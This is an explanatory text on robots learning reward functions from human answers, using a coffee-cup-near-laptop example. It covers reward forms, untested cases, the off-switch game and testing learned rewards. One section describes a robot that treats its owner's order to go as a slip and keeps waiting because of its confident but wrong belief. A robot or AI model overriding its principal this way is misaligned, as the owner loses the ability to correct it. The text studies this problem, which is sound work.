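A low β may mean that she is answering carelessly or that she is reacting consistently to tilt. Asking the same question twice can help to tell which. If she gives random wrong answers 40% of the time, her two answers will agree 52% of the time. If she is reacting consistently to tilt and slips only 10% of the time, they will agree 82% of the time. It would be worth checking the human answers about the robot hand and the pen this way, since more than half of them contradicted the official reward.

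The robot gets this warning only when her answers conflict with every reward function it has. At the original table, distance from the laptop explains all her answers, so there is no conflict. The robot cannot detect anything wrong until it encounters a tilted cup somewhere else.

### The form of the reward

A robot can also have the right features but combine them in the wrong way. If it can only learn that more distance from the laptop is better, it will keep the cup as far away as possible. It can't learn that its owner wants the cup about 30 centimetres away, within reach but clear of the keyboard.

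Callaghan compared three forms in simulation. With the first, the robot learns only the weights of the features; with the second, it also learns a target value for each feature; and with the third, called the grid form, it learns separate weights for low, middle and high values. The simulated teacher used one of these forms, and the robot used either the same one or a different one. The table gives the average final reward on the pizza task with six features, when the robot could choose among all query types.

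| Teacher's form | Robot learns weights only | Robot learns weights and targets | Robot learns a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.630 |
| Weights and targets | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.803 |
| Grid | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.999 |

Robots usually learned best from a teacher with the same form. In the table's one exception, the simpler robot did slightly better with the teacher who had targets, but the difference is well within the variation between the ten sessions. Matching forms mattered much less when the robots learned to land the spacecraft, and it did not help with every type of query. When robots could ask only for thumbs-up judgements, the one that shared the weights-only teacher's form did worst with her, scoring 0.19 while the other two robots scored about 0.39.

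More complicated forms were not always safer. The robot that learned targets as well as weights did worst with the grid teacher, and it also had more to learn from the same 20 questions. A household robot won't know its owner's form in advance, so it could keep several forms and compare how well each predicts her answers in new situations. Callaghan assumes that the robot has every relevant feature, so even matching the form perfectly would not have helped with the tilted cup.

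### What saved questions leave untested

Each way of sparing the owner effort leaves particular situations out of the robot's data.

| How the robot saves questions | What it fails to test |
|---|---|
| It stops when an answer would teach it too little | Cases it is already sure about, such as a level cup near the laptop |
| It shows easy comparisons that differ in one clear way | Features it holds constant, such as the tilt of the cup |
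| It asks when she is likely to reply | What she wants when she is busy |
| It waits for her to step in | Routes it avoids for no good reason |

Busy times can leave a gap in the answers and also skew them, through the non-response bias described earlier. The problem in the last row is the hardest to notice at home. If the robot has wrongly learned that its owner cares about keeping the cup away from the laptop, it takes a longer route, and she sees a level cup arrive a little late. She sees no mistake to correct, so the robot never learns that the detour was unnecessary. It may even count her silence as approval.

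Demonstrations also leave gaps, because people cannot demonstrate every situation. Bıyık and colleagues describe a driverless car that learns from demonstrations of merging in front of a few other drivers. It then meets an aggressive driver unlike any of them, and following the demonstrations causes an accident. The robot should therefore ask some of its questions about situations it has not seen, including those where it expects no surprise.

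### Deferring to someone who can be wrong

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses whether a robot that may have learned the wrong reward should let its owner overrule it. The robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her stop it. If she always judges correctly, announcing the plan is never worse than the other two options, because she stops the robot exactly when the plan would do harm. In the original laptop example, announcing the plan is worth 6, compared with 2 for acting at once. The advantage shrinks as she makes more mistakes and as the robot becomes surer of what she wants.

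Full obedience is therefore not always best for an owner who makes mistakes. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that a robot that infers her preferences can serve her better than one that follows every order literally, but that this advantage can disappear if the robot has the wrong features or the wrong idea of how rational she is. They suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. Armstrong and Mindermann cite this work as evidence that a wrong model can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

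The tilted cup shows why. After five rejections, the robot puts the odds that she minds the laptop at about 39,000 to 1. When it is then holding a level cup, she tells it to go straight past. The robot assumes she is wrong one time in ten, so her order only lowers the odds to about 4,400 to 1. It treats the order as a slip and waits, even though the order could have shown it that its own belief was mistaken. She would have to give the order five times before the robot went.

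One remedy is to have the robot reserve some probability for reasons not on its list. Suppose it reserves 5% and considers either order equally likely under an unknown reason. The probability of an unknown reason then rises to 21% after one order to go past the laptop and 57% after two. The robot should then ask her what it has misunderstood. The 5% is a guess, and a larger reserve would make the robot ask more often after ordinary slips.

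The robot can also treat orders to stop differently from orders to go. A mistaken order to stop usually just delays a coffee, while a mistaken order to go could ruin a laptop. An owner could reasonably expect the robot to obey orders to stop at once and to check orders to go when the stakes are high. This would not suit every task, since stopping halfway through pouring a hot drink can also do harm.

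### Acting before the doubt is settled

A robot that allows for two possible reasons can often find an action that is acceptable under both. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the owner minding tilt and 10% to her minding the laptop instead. Carrying a level cup past the laptop is worth 10 if she minds tilt and −10 if she minds the laptop, for an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A slower route that keeps the cup level and far from the laptop is worth 7 in either case. A robot that maximises the average takes the first route, while a cautious one takes the second, giving up 1 on average to avoid a 10% chance of −10.

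Skalse and Abate suggest using planning methods that allow for an error in the reward, examining learned rewards more closely, and drawing on other sources of data. However, a robot can be cautious only about features it considers, so one that has never considered tilt will stay even farther from the laptop but still tip the cup.

A learned reward has to be tested in situations that its training data missed. Researchers can set aside whole kinds of situation, such as every delivery to the sofa, rather than random answers, and check whether the reward learned from the rest predicts the person's answers there. They can also have the robot plan with the learned reward and show the person the plan before it moves, since a plan often exploits whatever the reward leaves out. The coffee task that Merker and colleagues simulated had eight features. Changing each feature alone takes eight tests, but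 testing every combination takes 256 even if each feature has only two values, so a household robot can only test a sample of them.

Passing a few checks is weak evidence that a learned reward is correct. Even if the owner never makes a mistake, a reward that is wrong in 10% of new situations has a 35% chance of passing ten random checks and a 4% chance of passing thirty.

The robot can spread further checks over its working life. Suppose it asks one question every fifty deliveries about a route it would normally avoid, and each question counts as a loss of 1, or 0.02 per delivery. If there is a 5% chance that it is avoiding the laptop for no reason, and this loses a prompt coffee worth 10 on one delivery in five, the expected loss is 0.1 per delivery for as long as the mistake lasts. The checks are then worth making if they find the mistake reasonably soon. The robot must choose them without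 relying on its own confidence, or it will keep skipping the level cup near the laptop.

A robot should ask a question straight away after some changes, such as a different table, a new person in the house or a new gripper. If the new gripper spills one cup in a hundred instead of one in ten, the robot cannot tell from the owner's old answers whether she still wants it to keep away from her laptop, however sure of those answers it was before the change.
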